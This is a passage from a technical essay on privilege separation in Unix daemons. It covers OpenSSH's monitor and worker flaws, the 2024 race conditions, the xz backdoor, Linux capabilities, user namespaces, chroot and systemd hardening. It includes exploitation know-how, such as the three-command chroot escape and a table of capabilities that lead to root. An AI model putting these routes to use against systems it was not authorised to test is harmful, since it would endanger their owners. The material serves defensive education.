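An attacker who takes over a worker can try to exploit a mistake in how the monitor handles the worker's requests. The developers have fixed several. OpenSSH 4.5, released in 2006, fixed one that weakened the monitor's check that authentication had succeeded (CVE-2006-5794). The developers knew of no way to exploit it without a second flaw.

OpenSSH 7.0 fixed two more flaws in 2015, both in its support for PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), the framework many Unix systems use to check logins. When the worker started a PAM login, it sent the user name again, and the monitor accepted this name even though it had already stored one. An attacker who controlled a worker and had a valid account could therefore log in as someone else (CVE-2015-6563). The developers removed the name from the request. The other flaw was a memory error in the monitor that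 an attacker could trigger from the worker (CVE-2015-6564).

The shared memory for zlib was another route to the monitor. Some compilers could optimise away its bounds checks, which might have let an attacker use a worker to attack the monitor (CVE-2016-10012). OpenSSH 7.4 removed the shared memory in December 2016 and also closed a theoretical leak of the server's private key into the memory of its child processes.

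All of these attacks required the attacker to take over a worker first. Without privilege separation, that step alone would have given the attacker root.

### Restricting the worker's system calls

The worker can still use the network, and Provos and colleagues warned that an attacker could take advantage of other machines that trust the server's address. They suggested restricting the worker further with an outside tool such as Systrace, which controls system calls.

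OpenSSH 5.9 built this kind of restriction into sshd in 2011, and version 6.0 added a seccomp filter for Linux the next year. The filter lets the worker use the descriptors it already has but stops it from opening new files or connections. It also makes kernel bugs harder to exploit, and MIT CSAIL lists such exploits as one way around the design.

OpenSSH 9.1 had a memory error that clients could trigger before logging in (CVE-2023-25136). The error was in the worker, which was confined to the empty directory and, on most major systems, also sandboxed. The developers did not believe it was exploitable.

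The filter needs maintenance because the calls a program makes can change with the system around it. Version 10.6p2 had to allow one more call, `restart_syscall`, according to the release notes in Hansteen (2026), *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*. Apple removed the programming interface that the macOS sandbox depended on and offered no obvious replacement. As a result, sshd no longer supports sandboxing when built with version 27 or later of Apple's development kit, according to the notes for version 10.6 by OpenSSH (2026).

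Until July 2026, sshd on Linux also logged an error and kept running if it failed to turn on the filter, in order to support systems without seccomp. Version 10.4 makes this failure fatal, according to OpenSSH (2026), as well as a failure to set `NO_NEW_PRIVS`, which prevents a process from gaining rights by starting a setuid program. Administrators whose systems lack these features now have to disable the sandbox when they build OpenSSH. The old behaviour resembled a daemon ignoring a failed `setuid` call, except that the worker still ran without root.

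### The two race conditions of 2024

In July 2024 Qualys announced a flaw in sshd that could give root access to an attacker who had not logged in (CVE-2024-6387). When a client runs out of time to log in, a signal handler in sshd records the timeout. The handler called library functions that are unsafe if the signal arrives while the process is managing its memory. Sendmail's 2006 race condition was the same kind of error.

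OpenSSH had already fixed this bug once. Solar Designer notes that Mark Dowd discovered the original version (CVE-2006-5051). A later change reintroduced it in version 8.5p1, and it remained through 9.7p1.

The handler ran in privileged code, so the worker's restrictions did not apply. OpenSSH (2024) reports that Qualys demonstrated the attack on 32-bit Linux, where it took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections under lab conditions. The developers believed an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one. OpenBSD was not vulnerable.

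A week later, Solar Designer announced a related race condition in the OpenSSH package of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 (CVE-2024-6409). Red Hat had added code to a cleanup function, and the signal handler could call that function at an unsafe moment. This time the handler ran in the worker. An attacker who exploited it would have been confined to the worker's empty directory, unprivileged account and sandbox, and would have needed another flaw to gain root. Because the two mistakes were so similar and occurred in the same daemon, the difference in their consequences is good evidence for the split.

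The first race also shows that the number of requests the privileged side accepts is an incomplete measure of its exposure. Privileged code also has to keep time, write logs and clean up after failed logins, and a stranger can influence when it does these things without sending the monitor a malformed request.

Version 9.8 fixed that race and made it harder to carry out attacks that need many attempts. sshd now records addresses that repeatedly fail to log in or cause it to crash, and refuses their connections for a period that grows with each offence. This should slow an attack that takes hours of connections, although an attacker with many addresses can spread the attempts among them.

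### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to xz Utils, a compression package. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent years gaining its developers' trust, become a maintainer, and hidden a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 (CVE-2024-3094).

OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified sshd to tell systemd, the program that starts services, when it was ready. The modified sshd loaded systemd's library, which loaded the xz library. The backdoor in xz then took over a function that sshd uses to check RSA signatures. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

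Privilege separation did not stop the malicious code because sshd loads its libraries when it starts, before it creates a worker, so the code was already inside processes that ran as root.

Provos and colleagues had counted protection from bugs in other people's libraries as an advantage of privilege separation, and the zlib flaw supported them. That flaw was accidental, and strangers could trigger it only by sending data, which the worker handled. But malicious code in a library can run without the program passing it a stranger's data. The 2003 line count does not measure this danger, because it counts the library code that sshd uses, while any code in a loaded library can act with the full rights of the process.

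When Freund made his report, the bad versions had mostly reached only test and development releases of Linux. The following July, OpenSSH 9.8 removed the reason for the modification by adding its own code to notify systemd, which according to OpenSSH does not depend on systemd's library.

### From one program to three

Until version 9.8, the listening process, the monitor and the worker all ran the same program. The worker began as a copy of the monitor, so it contained code it did not need before login and any secret the monitor had not erased. Much of its memory also had the same layout as the monitor's, so an attacker who learned an address in one would often know it for the other.

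The developers have since divided sshd into three programs. In OpenSSH 9.8 they moved the code that handles a connection into `sshd-session`. The listening program, still called `sshd`, became much smaller because it no longer has to support the SSH protocol. The same release removed the last support for running without privilege separation, which by then required changing the source code.

In April 2025, version 10.0 moved the code for the authentication phase into a third program, `sshd-auth`. This code, which is the most exposed to strangers, has an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection (OpenSSH, 2025). It is also removed from memory once the user has logged in. In Alice's login, `sshd-auth` is now the first worker, and `sshd-session` serves as both the monitor and the worker that later runs with her rights.

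Separate programs have to send each other information that a copied process would already have. Version 10.0 fixed a bug that could stop sshd from accepting any connections if its configuration was too large to fit into a socket buffer. The release also improved debug logging, because some messages from the new processes had been getting lost.

In version 10.4, the developers rewrote much of the configuration code so that the programs could exchange settings more exactly. They also added stricter checks on the connection state that the processes pass to each other. The developers say these checks "somewhat" harden the server against attacks on `sshd-auth` and `sshd-session`. The rewrite broke one PAM setting and some settings for GSSAPI, an interface for login systems such as Kerberos. The developers fixed them in version 10.5, released in August 2026.

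Version 10.5 also exposes less code to clients that haven't logged in. sshd now checks that a client's public key is of an allowed type before parsing it, so at least some of the parsing code is no longer reachable before login. OpenSSH (2026) credits the idea to Christopher Paul Rohlf of Anthropic. When a logged-in client asks the server to prove that it holds its private keys, sshd now signs at most once with each key per request.

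Version 10.6, released in October 2026, dealt with a weakness that Provos and colleagues had anticipated in their 2003 paper. They wrote that privilege separation has to end at login on a system without descriptor passing. On a few old systems, including SCO OpenServer 5 and QNX 6, creating a terminal also requires root, and the process serving a logged-in user kept root's rights. OpenSSH's developers say a user could exploit this to bind low-numbered ports or connect to local sockets as root. They disabled the forwarding features involved and plan to drop support for these systems unless someone finds an alternative.

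Version 10.6 also had to address compression again. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann had shown that someone who can send data through one channel of a connection may be able to recover secrets from another. All the channels share one record of earlier data for compression, so the attacker can tell from the length of the encrypted traffic whether their text matches something already sent. OpenSSH turned off this part of compression. Separating root from the worker doesn't prevent such a leak, because the attacker doesn't need to take over a process. The problem is more like the one Bernstein complained about in the Netscape DNS helper, where data from one source could affect data from another.

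### When the password check is wrong

OpenSSH 10.6p2, released on 5 November 2026 and the newest version as of that month, works around a flaw that let strangers log in without a valid password. The flaw affects Linux systems that use musl, a lightweight C standard library, and run sshd without PAM. Alpine Linux is the best-known example.

In general terms, musl's password-hashing function could fail and return an error marker identical to the placeholder the system stores for an account with no usable password. sshd compared the two, found a match, and accepted the login.

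In the 2003 design the monitor makes this comparison, so privilege separation cannot protect against a mistake in it. The worker passes on the attacker's password as usual and the monitor returns the wrong result, so the attacker does not have to take over the worker.

The flaw does not always give an attacker root access. OpenSSH refuses password logins for root by default, according to iTnews' *Lightweight Linux distros vulnerable to \*sshole password bypass*. But Alpine's official cloud images come with an account that has no password and can become root without one. On those images, an attacker could take over the server if another account had a password.

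iTnews traces part of the flaw to a security fix from 2016. Attackers had been able to find out which user names existed by timing how long sshd took to reject a password. The fix made sshd do a dummy check based on a real account's details when an account had no real hash, and this helped create the conditions for the new flaw. OpenSSH's developers consider the root cause to be outside their program, while musl's author, Rich Felker, seems to blame OpenSSH. Tom's Hardware's *Combined flaws let anyone into Alpine Linux and other distros* concludes that they share the blame. That seems fair, because musl returned an unusual error value and sshd treated it as a valid hash.

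Özgün Kültekin, the researcher who reported the flaw, found it with the help of AI agents. He built sshd with and without musl and PAM, and tried about 17,600 unusual logins. Hansteen quotes the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller as saying that AI agents have recently rediscovered several bugs, sometimes within hours. His team therefore published the workaround the day after learning of the problem, and now releases fixes more often instead of waiting for the next planned version. Within days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. The news site Cybernews reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 12 November to fix their systems.

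## Can root itself be divided into smaller privileges?

OpenSSH's monitor runs as root because it has to read the password hashes and start processes under other users' IDs. Running as root also lets it load kernel modules and set the clock, which it never needs to do. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into Linux capabilities, so a program can have one without the others. This works well for binding low-numbered ports. But when the security developer Brad Spengler went through the list in 2011, he found that more than half the capabilities could each give an attacker full root.

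### What the kernel checks

On Linux, most privileged operations depend on a specific capability rather than on user ID 0. A process needs `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` to bind a port below 1024, `CAP_CHOWN` to change a file's owner, and `CAP_SYS_TIME` to set the clock. The Linux man-pages list 41 capabilities. Root processes can do nearly everything because they normally have all of them.

Each process has five sets of capabilities. (Strictly, each thread in a process has its own.)

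| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Effective | The capabilities that the kernel checks |
| Permitted | Those that the process may put in its effective set |
| Inheritable | Those that it can pass to a new program if the program's file also lists them as inheritable |
| Bounding | The most that a program's file can grant it |
| Ambient | Those that it passes to any new program whose file has no special rights |

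A process can remove a capability from its effective set and restore it later, much as it can drop root temporarily by keeping 0 as its saved user ID. If it removes the capability from its permitted set, it can regain it only by running a setuid-root program or a file that grants the capability. If it also removes the capability from its bounding and inheritable sets, running such a file no longer restores it.

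When a process drops root by changing all its user IDs from 0 to nonzero values, the kernel also clears its permitted, effective and ambient capability sets. To keep one capability, a daemon must first set a flag that preserves the permitted set. It then changes its user IDs, removes the capabilities it does not need, and puts the remaining one back in its effective set.

### One web server, started in two ways

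Since Linux 2.6.24, an executable file can carry capabilities of its own. It has a permitted set, an inheritable set and a single effective bit. Ubuntu's *Privilege restriction* suggests using these to reduce the need for setuid programs. When a process runs a new program, the kernel combines the file's sets with the process's own:

```
new ambient   = empty, if the file is setuid or setgid or has capabilities
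                old ambient, otherwise

new permitted = (old inheritable & file inheritable)
              | (file permitted & old bounding)
              | new ambient

new effective = new permitted, if the file's effective bit is set
                new ambient, otherwise
```

Here `&` keeps the capabilities that are in both sets, and `|` combines two sets. The inheritable and bounding sets stay the same. (Root gets special treatment, described below.)

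Suppose a web server runs under the account `www` and needs only `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE`. The administrator can attach that capability to the server's file and set the effective bit. Alternatively, a launcher that already has the capability can add it to its own inheritable and ambient sets, then start an ordinary file. If the bounding set is full, the rule gives:

| Term | File with the capability | Ambient set |
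|---|---|---|
| Old inheritable & file inheritable | Empty | Empty, because the file lists nothing |
| File permitted & old bounding | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Empty |
| New ambient | Empty | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| **New permitted** | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| **New effective** | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` | `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` |

Both methods give the server the same single capability, but they differ in who else can get it. Anyone allowed to run the marked file gets the capability, whereas the launcher gives it only to the programs it starts. But a capability from a file normally disappears when the server runs another program. Serge Hallyn (2012), who maintains the capability code, considers this an advantage over setuid root, because an attacker who makes the program start a shell does not automatically get a privileged one. An ambient capability does pass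 to the shell, so a careful server removes it from its permitted set after binding the port, which also removes it from the ambient set.

The kernel also refuses to start a program if its file has the effective bit set but the process cannot obtain every capability in the file's permitted set. This prevents failures like the Sendmail flaw of 2000, in which a privileged program ran without a capability it relied on.

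### Why Linux needed the ambient set

Before Linux 4.3, the rule had no ambient term. An ordinary file has empty capability sets, so a non-root user lost every capability when running one. The Linux kernel's *capabilities* patch, which added the ambient set in 2015, calls the older kind of inheritance "basically useless". An administrator could get around this loss by giving nearly every executable a full inheritable set, but according to the patch, nobody did so and most filesystems did not support it.

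The idea of ambient capabilities came from Christoph Lameter. *Allow normal inheritance for a configurable set of capabilities* (Lameter, 2015) gives the example of programs that control network cards directly instead of leaving this to the kernel. Andy Lutomirski's final version clears the ambient set when a process runs a setuid program or one with file capabilities, so that a user can't use ambient capabilities to interfere with that program.

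Service managers such as systemd can now start a daemon under its own account with only the capabilities it needs. Android does this for wificond, a Wi-Fi service. In the Android Open Source Project's example, it runs as the user `wifi` with two capabilities, `CAP_NET_RAW` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`.

### The capability that became "the new root"

Dividing root helps only if the pieces are small, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is very large. It covers mounting filesystems, setting disk quotas, changing the machine's name, administering many device drivers and much else. Kerrisk (2012) called it "the new root" in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* after counting how often each capability appears in the kernel's source code. The last row below comes from his 2019 update in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*.

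| Kernel version and code counted | Uses of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Uses of all capabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, without drivers or code for processors other than x86 | 23 | 147 | 16% |
| 3.2, with the same exclusions | 167 | 552 | 30% |
| 3.2, all code | 451 | 1,167 | 39% |
| 5.2, all code | – | – | just over 45% |

Kerrisk blames the overuse of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` partly on Linux's development process. No central authority decided which capability should control a new feature, and developers had little guidance. They knew that system administrators would probably use the feature, so they often chose `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` because of its name. As a result, many privileged programs need this capability, and an attacker who takes over one of them has several ways to gain all the other capabilities.

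The counts show how often a programmer who wants to grant one small power has to grant `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` instead. They do not measure danger directly, since a single use can be enough to give an attacker control of the machine.

Kernel developers have created narrower capabilities that cover some of the powers of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Linux 2.6.37 added `CAP_SYSLOG` for the kernel's log. Linux 5.8 added `CAP_PERFMON` for performance monitoring and `CAP_BPF` for running small programs inside the kernel, and 5.9 added `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE` for saving and restoring processes. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still grants the powers added in 5.8 and 5.9, so a program runs with fewer privileges only if someone gives it the narrower capability instead.

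Splitting can also go too far. The Linux man-pages advise kernel developers to avoid `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` if possible, but also not to create a capability for a single use. One commenter on Kerrisk's article saw little security benefit in having forty capabilities instead of one if each is equivalent to root. Another preferred to put new features under `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, because adding them to a smaller capability could silently give more power to programs that already had it.

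### Which capabilities lead back to root

In grsecurity's *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2011), Spengler assumes that an attacker controls a process with an ordinary user ID and one capability. He found a way from there to full root for 19 of the 35 capabilities that Linux then had. These are some of them:

| Capability | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|
| `CAP_CHOWN` | Take ownership of `/etc/shadow` and change the root password |
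| `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` | Read the password hashes or root's SSH keys |
| `CAP_SETUID` | Switch to user ID 0 and run a new program |
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Mount a directory containing altered programs over the real ones |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Take control of another process that has more rights |
| `CAP_SYS_BOOT` | Load a different kernel |

Spengler marked three of the 19 as depending on the system. `CAP_IPC_OWNER`, for example, helps an attacker only if a privileged program trusts data it exchanges with other processes. He thought three more capabilities would very likely lead to root in practice, for instance by letting the attacker redirect a service's traffic to a fake version that collects passwords. He knew of no route from the remaining 13, which include `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE`. The total varied as he revised the list. A message on the Dailydave mailing list quotes 18, and LWN's *Spengler*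 (2011) gives 20. Linux has added six capabilities since.

A process gains little by dropping capabilities if it keeps user ID 0. When such a process runs a new program, the kernel normally treats the file as if it granted every capability, so the process regains everything in its bounding set. Root also owns the system's programs, so the process can overwrite them under ordinary file permissions without any capability. A Linux setting turns off root's special treatment when running programs, but root still owns the files.

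Excluding programs that an administrator ran only briefly, nine programs on Spengler's own machine needed capabilities after startup, including cron, Apache, Postfix and sshd. Each needed at least one of the 19. A login server can hardly avoid this, because sshd needs `CAP_SETUID` to start a shell as Alice, and the same capability lets it become root just as easily. Spengler notes that a program with privilege separation can keep these capabilities out of the part that faces the network. In sshd, the split between monitor and worker provides that protection, and dividing root would add little.

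His list covers what programs need, which may be much less than what they have. A root daemon that drops no capabilities has all 41, even if it uses only one. There are few measurements of how many programs hold capabilities they never use, and a 2011 inventory of one machine is too narrow to replace them.

### What a missing capability still prevents

Most of Spengler's routes require an attacker to have full control of the process. Readers replying to LWN pointed out that many bugs give an attacker less control. Suppose cron, which runs programs at set times, handles a temporary file so carelessly that a local user can make it write to a path of their choice. If cron runs as root, the user can overwrite `/etc/shadow`. If it runs under its own account with only `CAP_SETUID` and `CAP_SETGID`, the kernel blocks the write. Cron could still switch to user ID 0, but the user can't make it do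 so with this bug.

A commenter from the PaX Team, which develops memory protections for Linux, answered that an attacker with less control over a program can do less under either system. That doesn't really answer the cron example, because the attacker has the same control in both cases but gains root in only one. Another reader stressed that some of the routes are slow because the attacker must wait for an administrator to type a password. The commenter had a better answer to this, writing that two days is nothing to a real attacker.

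Spengler accepted that his routes work only if the attacker controls what the process executes. He wanted to combine capabilities with protections that stop attackers from running their own code.

### User namespaces

A change that gave capabilities to ordinary users provides better evidence that missing capabilities stop attacks. A user namespace is a group of processes with its own user IDs and capabilities. Since Linux 3.8, any user has been able to create one, according to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*. Alice's process can have user ID 0 and every capability inside the namespace while remaining user 1000 outside it.

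These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the namespace. Alice can create and configure a separate network inside it and mount certain kinds of filesystem. She still can't load a kernel module, set the clock or mount a disk. When she opens a file, the kernel checks her user ID outside the namespace, so she can't read `/etc/shadow` either. Programs such as browsers and container tools can use these namespaces to build sandboxes without starting as root.

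The drawback is that Alice can now reach kernel code that only root could use before. Even if user namespaces themselves work perfectly, she can exploit a bug in that code to become root on the whole machine. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, wrote in 2023 that 44 percent of the exploits in a Google report needed unprivileged user namespaces to get capabilities. In Debian's *Bug#1012547* (2022), a user asked Debian to turn the feature off by default and listed six kernel flaws from 2019 to 2022 that this would have mitigated.

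As smcv (2024) explains on a mailing list, turning the feature off means that sandboxing tools such as bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox have to be setuid-root, so a bug in one of them could give a local user root. Leaving it on, however, means relying on more of the kernel to be secure. Debian leaves the feature on by default but has kept a switch for turning it off.

Ubuntu sought a compromise in versions 23.10 and 24.04, which introduced a restriction based on AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies a policy, called a profile, to each program. Only programs with a suitable profile get full use of user namespaces. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* proposes a startup check that turns off the restriction if the kernel does not support the profiles needed for these exceptions.

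Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* reports that Qualys found three ways around the restriction. One uses busybox, a shell that Ubuntu installs by default. Its profile allows user namespaces because Ubuntu can't predict how people will use it, so an attacker can start busybox and create a namespace. Ubuntu does not count the bypasses as vulnerabilities, because they give an attacker no more than most distributions already allow. It argues that the restriction still helps when an attacker takes over a program that cannot start such a shell, and it plans to tighten the rules.

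The restriction also depends on AppArmor being secure. In 2026 Qualys found nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor's kernel code. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*, their effects included removing security controls and letting a local user become root.

An attack called Dirty Frag tested Ubuntu's approach in May 2026. It combines two kernel flaws that let a local user alter the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) reports that one flaw requires the user to create a namespace, so Ubuntu's restriction blocked it. The other needs no namespace and is in a network module that most distributions do not include but Ubuntu loads by default, so the attack still gave root on Ubuntu.

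Attackers can also exploit kernel code that processes can reach without any capability. In September 2026 the security firm DepthFirst published an exploit for a flaw in Unix-domain sockets (CVE-2026-80521), which programs on the same machine use to communicate. An unprivileged process in a standard container can reach the flaw through ordinary operations and become root on the host (Whittaker, 2026, *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*). Kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 were still vulnerable when the exploit appeared.

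## What do chroot, dedicated accounts and systemd settings add?

An administrator can restrict a daemon without changing its code, because whatever starts the daemon can set limits that it inherits. The oldest ways to do this are chroot and separate user accounts. On most Linux systems, systemd starts the daemons, and an administrator can add many more limits with a few lines in a text file. These limits greatly help protect the rest of the machine from a daemon that an attacker has taken over, but they offer much less protection for the data the daemon itself handles. Many packaged daemons still run without them.

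### chroot

The chroot call changes a process's root directory, where the kernel starts looking when a path begins with `/`. If a process has `/srv/web` as its root directory and opens `/etc/shadow`, the kernel looks for `/srv/web/etc/shadow`, which probably doesn't exist. Child processes inherit this root directory. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call only changes "an ingredient in the pathname resolution process" and is not intended for security.

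An attacker who takes over the process can still connect to other machines, send signals to processes with the same user ID, and attack the kernel through system calls. Files the process opened before the chroot stay open, even if they are outside the new root directory.

A process that is still root can also leave, as the manual shows in three steps:

```
mkdir foo
chroot foo
cd ..
```

A process normally cannot climb above its root directory, because `..` has no effect there. But chroot does not change the working directory, so after `chroot foo` the root directory is `foo` while the process is still in the directory above it. It can then repeat `cd ..` up to the real top of the filesystem without passing through `foo`. A root process could also escape by loading a kernel module or taking control of a process outside the chroot. A daemon therefore has to give up root privileges immediately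 after calling chroot, as OpenSSH's worker does.

Even without root privileges, a process can escape a chroot if someone moves a directory out of the confined area while the process is in it. Upkeep is a more common problem, because the new root directory needs copies of every library and configuration file that the daemon opens after calling chroot. OpenSSH's worker can use an empty directory because it doesn't need to open any of these files.

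### One account for each daemon

Unix systems have long had an account called `nobody`, which is supposed to own no files. A daemon that needs no rights can run under it, but the protection weakens when two daemons share the account. The kernel lets processes with the same user ID send each other signals and, on some systems, read each other's memory. Each daemon can also change any file that the other creates. An attacker who takes over a minor daemon can then interfere with a more important one. Giving each daemon its own account prevents this.

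systemd can create such accounts automatically. With `DynamicUser=yes`, it picks an unused user ID when the service starts and releases it when the service stops. Another service may later receive the same number, and with it any files the first one left behind. According to Debian's copy of the systemd manual, the setting therefore also gives the service private temporary directories and stops it from writing to most of the filesystem. Files that have to survive a restart go in a directory that systemd manages for the service.

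### Hardening one service file

Suppose the small web server described earlier, without its private pages, is called `webd`. If its service file only names the program to run, systemd starts it as root. A hardened version might look like this:

```
[Service]
ExecStart=/usr/sbin/webd
User=www
AmbientCapabilities=CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE
ProtectSystem=strict
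ReadWritePaths=/var/log/webd
PrivateTmp=yes
SystemCallFilter=@system-service
```

`User=www` makes systemd switch accounts before it runs `webd`, so an attacker who takes over the server doesn't get root. `webd` also no longer needs its own code for dropping root, which programmers often get wrong. If it still has that code, it may fail to start, because emptying the list of supplementary groups requires privilege and a carefully written program exits when that call fails. The server also loses access to files that only root can read, and it needs the ambient capability on the next line to bind port 80.

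`NoNewPrivileges` sets the `NO_NEW_PRIVS` flag, which sshd also uses. The flag stops a process from gaining rights by running setuid programs or files with capabilities, so an attacker who controls `webd` can't become root by exploiting a flaw in a setuid-root program on the same machine. The setting often breaks email because many programs send mail by running `/usr/sbin/sendmail`, which relies on the set-group-ID program postdrop on a Postfix system and is itself setuid-root on an Exim system. Trent Buck (2023), an administrator who posted his hardening rules to a Debian mailing list, doesn't try to harden services that send mail this way. He finds hardening much easier if services connect to the mail server over SMTP.

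`CapabilityBoundingSet` limits the capabilities that the process can ever obtain from a program file. For `webd` it is mainly a second barrier, since the two previous settings already block the usual routes. It matters more for a daemon that has to stay root, because it can, for example, stop that daemon from loading kernel modules. But root still owns most files, which is why *Systemd Hardening*, an administrator's online notes, recommends a separate account with one added capability instead. If the set omits a capability that the daemon rarely uses, the failure may appear only weeks later. The bounding set also doesn't apply inside a new user namespace, so blocking that route requires `RestrictNamespaces`.

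`ProtectSystem=strict` makes nearly the whole filesystem read-only for the service, except the log directory on the next line. File permissions already stop `www` from writing to most places, so the setting helps where they are too loose. For instance, if `www` owns the site's pages, it can stop an attacker from adding malicious code to them. It breaks uploads and self-updating software until the administrator lists the directories they write to. Like chroot, it can fail against a process with enough privilege, because `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` lets a process remount the filesystem as writable.

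`PrivateTmp` gives the service its own `/tmp`. SUSE's *Securing systemd* calls the shared `/tmp` a major source of security problems, such as symlink attacks. If `webd` always writes to `/tmp/webd.cache`, a local user could first create a symlink with that name that points to the server's log, and `webd` might then overwrite the log. With a private `/tmp`, `webd` never encounters the link. Linux can now block many such attacks even without `PrivateTmp`. Fedora's draft packaging rules exempt services from the setting if they use `/tmp` to exchange files with other programs, because a private `/tmp` would break them.

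`SystemCallFilter` sets up a seccomp filter. Systemd's developers maintain `@system-service`, a list of system calls that ordinary services need. It leaves out calls for mounting filesystems and loading kernel modules, among others, so an attacker can't exploit kernel flaws reachable only through those calls. By default the kernel kills a process that makes a forbidden call, so a daemon can crash if an updated library starts making one. Buck warns that very old versions of systemd accept a filter but don't understand group names such as `@system-service`, and block every call.

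Newer settings may have no effect on some systems, because systemd prints a warning and ignores any setting it doesn't support, as Fedora's *Enable systemd service hardening features for default system services* explains. OpenSSH's developers recently stopped tolerating this kind of failure in sshd's own filter. Red Hat's *systemd secure services* says that administrators shouldn't rely on these features alone for containment, because what systemd can enforce varies between systems.

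### Socket activation

`webd` needs its one capability only to bind port 80, and systemd can bind it instead. The administrator writes a second file that tells systemd to listen on the port. systemd opens the socket as root, starts `webd` as `www`, and passes it the open socket as a file descriptor. `webd` can then run without capabilities, because accepting connections on an open socket requires none. systemd also keeps the socket open when `webd` restarts, so `webd` doesn't need root to bind the port again.

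inetd did something similar for qmail-smtpd, but it started a new process for each connection. With socket activation, one long-running daemon can accept them all. The daemon's code has to support this, so it isn't purely a matter of configuration. Buck found that the webmail program prayer could already do it, although its documentation didn't mention this, and he was able to take away its right to bind low ports. He notes that systemd had no equivalent of sshd's `MaxStartups` setting, which limits how many clients can be in the middle of logging in at once.

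### The exposure score

The command `systemd-analyze security`, which Poettering (2018) added to systemd, gives each service a score from 0 (least exposed) to 10. A service with no hardening settings gets about 9.6. The command runs a list of checks on the service's settings. According to systemd's source code, in *analyze security*, each check has a weight and produces a "badness" value within a fixed range. The score is a weighted average:

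```
score = 10 × sum(weight × badness / range) / sum(weight)
```

Suppose only three checks applied, with weights of 2,500, 1,000 and 500, and a service failed the first completely but passed the others. Its score would be 10 × 2,500 / 4,000 = 6.25, which systemd rounds up to 6.3. Systemd's *testsuite 65* lists 2,500 as the default weight for `PrivateNetwork`, which cuts a service off from the network. A web server that opens its own port has to fail that check, however well its programmers wrote it. It could pass with socket activation, because a socket that systemd opened outside the restriction keeps working.

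The score depends on the service's settings, not on its code. In Buck's list of scores from 2023, sshd scores 9.6, the same as a service with no protection, even though it confines its own worker to an empty directory and filters the worker's system calls. A PHP 5 web application scores 1.4 because Buck had restricted it heavily, although PHP's developers had stopped fixing security flaws in that version at the end of 2018. An attacker may well find the PHP application easier to take over than sshd, but could do less to the rest of the machine afterwards.

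The score can also vary with the systemd version. Ströder (2022), in *SystemCallFilter= and systemd-analyze security*, reported that the same service file scored 1.5 on one version and 3.0 on another. He traced the difference to filters that list forbidden system calls, which newer versions no longer counted. The score is still useful as a checklist for one service, and Buck thinks it is worth bringing most services down from about 9 to about 6.

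### How many services use these settings

The broadest measurement covers the related question of how many programs restrict themselves. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of nearly every package in four systems for calls to seccomp and similar mechanisms. They also counted the processes using such a mechanism on a clean installation just after it started.

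| System | Packages that call a mechanism directly | Processes using one after startup |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

The package figures do not include restrictions set in service files, and they count some programs many times. Debian's 406 packages include 97 versions of Firefox. OpenBSD probably leads among running processes partly because one project writes both the kernel and the basic daemons. OpenBSD's mechanism, pledge, is also easy to use, since a program only names the broad groups of system calls it will still need. The developer of gmid, a small server, needed 549 lines of code for seccomp but only 96 for pledge and its companion unveil, which limits access to files.

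There is less evidence on service files. Miller (2021) found in *systemd settings?* that only systemd's own services and upower, which monitors batteries, scored in the "OK" range on his Fedora desktop. Fedora had already introduced `PrivateTmp` for services in 2012 and promoted two more settings in 2014. But when Rahul Sundaram proposed a wider effort to adopt such settings for Fedora 40, the Apache web server package still used only `PrivateTmp`.

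Sundaram's proposal covered well over a hundred default services, each needing its own combination of settings. In the discussion, *F40 Change Proposal*, some participants preferred to turn on a few settings for every service and exempt those that would break, such as chronyd, which has to set the clock. Sundaram thought this was too risky for software from outside Fedora. Fedora's steering committee approved the service-by-service plan without opposition.

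Package maintainers often didn't respond, and some wanted the changes to go to the original developers first. Moloney (2024) opened Fedora's tracking record for the work in January, and maintainers had merged three changes by late March. Fedora postponed the plan twice and dropped it in February 2025 because of inactivity.

openSUSE was less cautious. In 2021 its security team began adding a standard block of settings to service files automatically, as in a change by Segitz (2021) to a service called parsec. The requests to maintainers said that nobody had tested the changes. After one maintainer had not replied for a month, a colleague accepted the request "to see what might break". Another maintainer accepted a similar change but thought it would be more convenient to alter the defaults in systemd itself.

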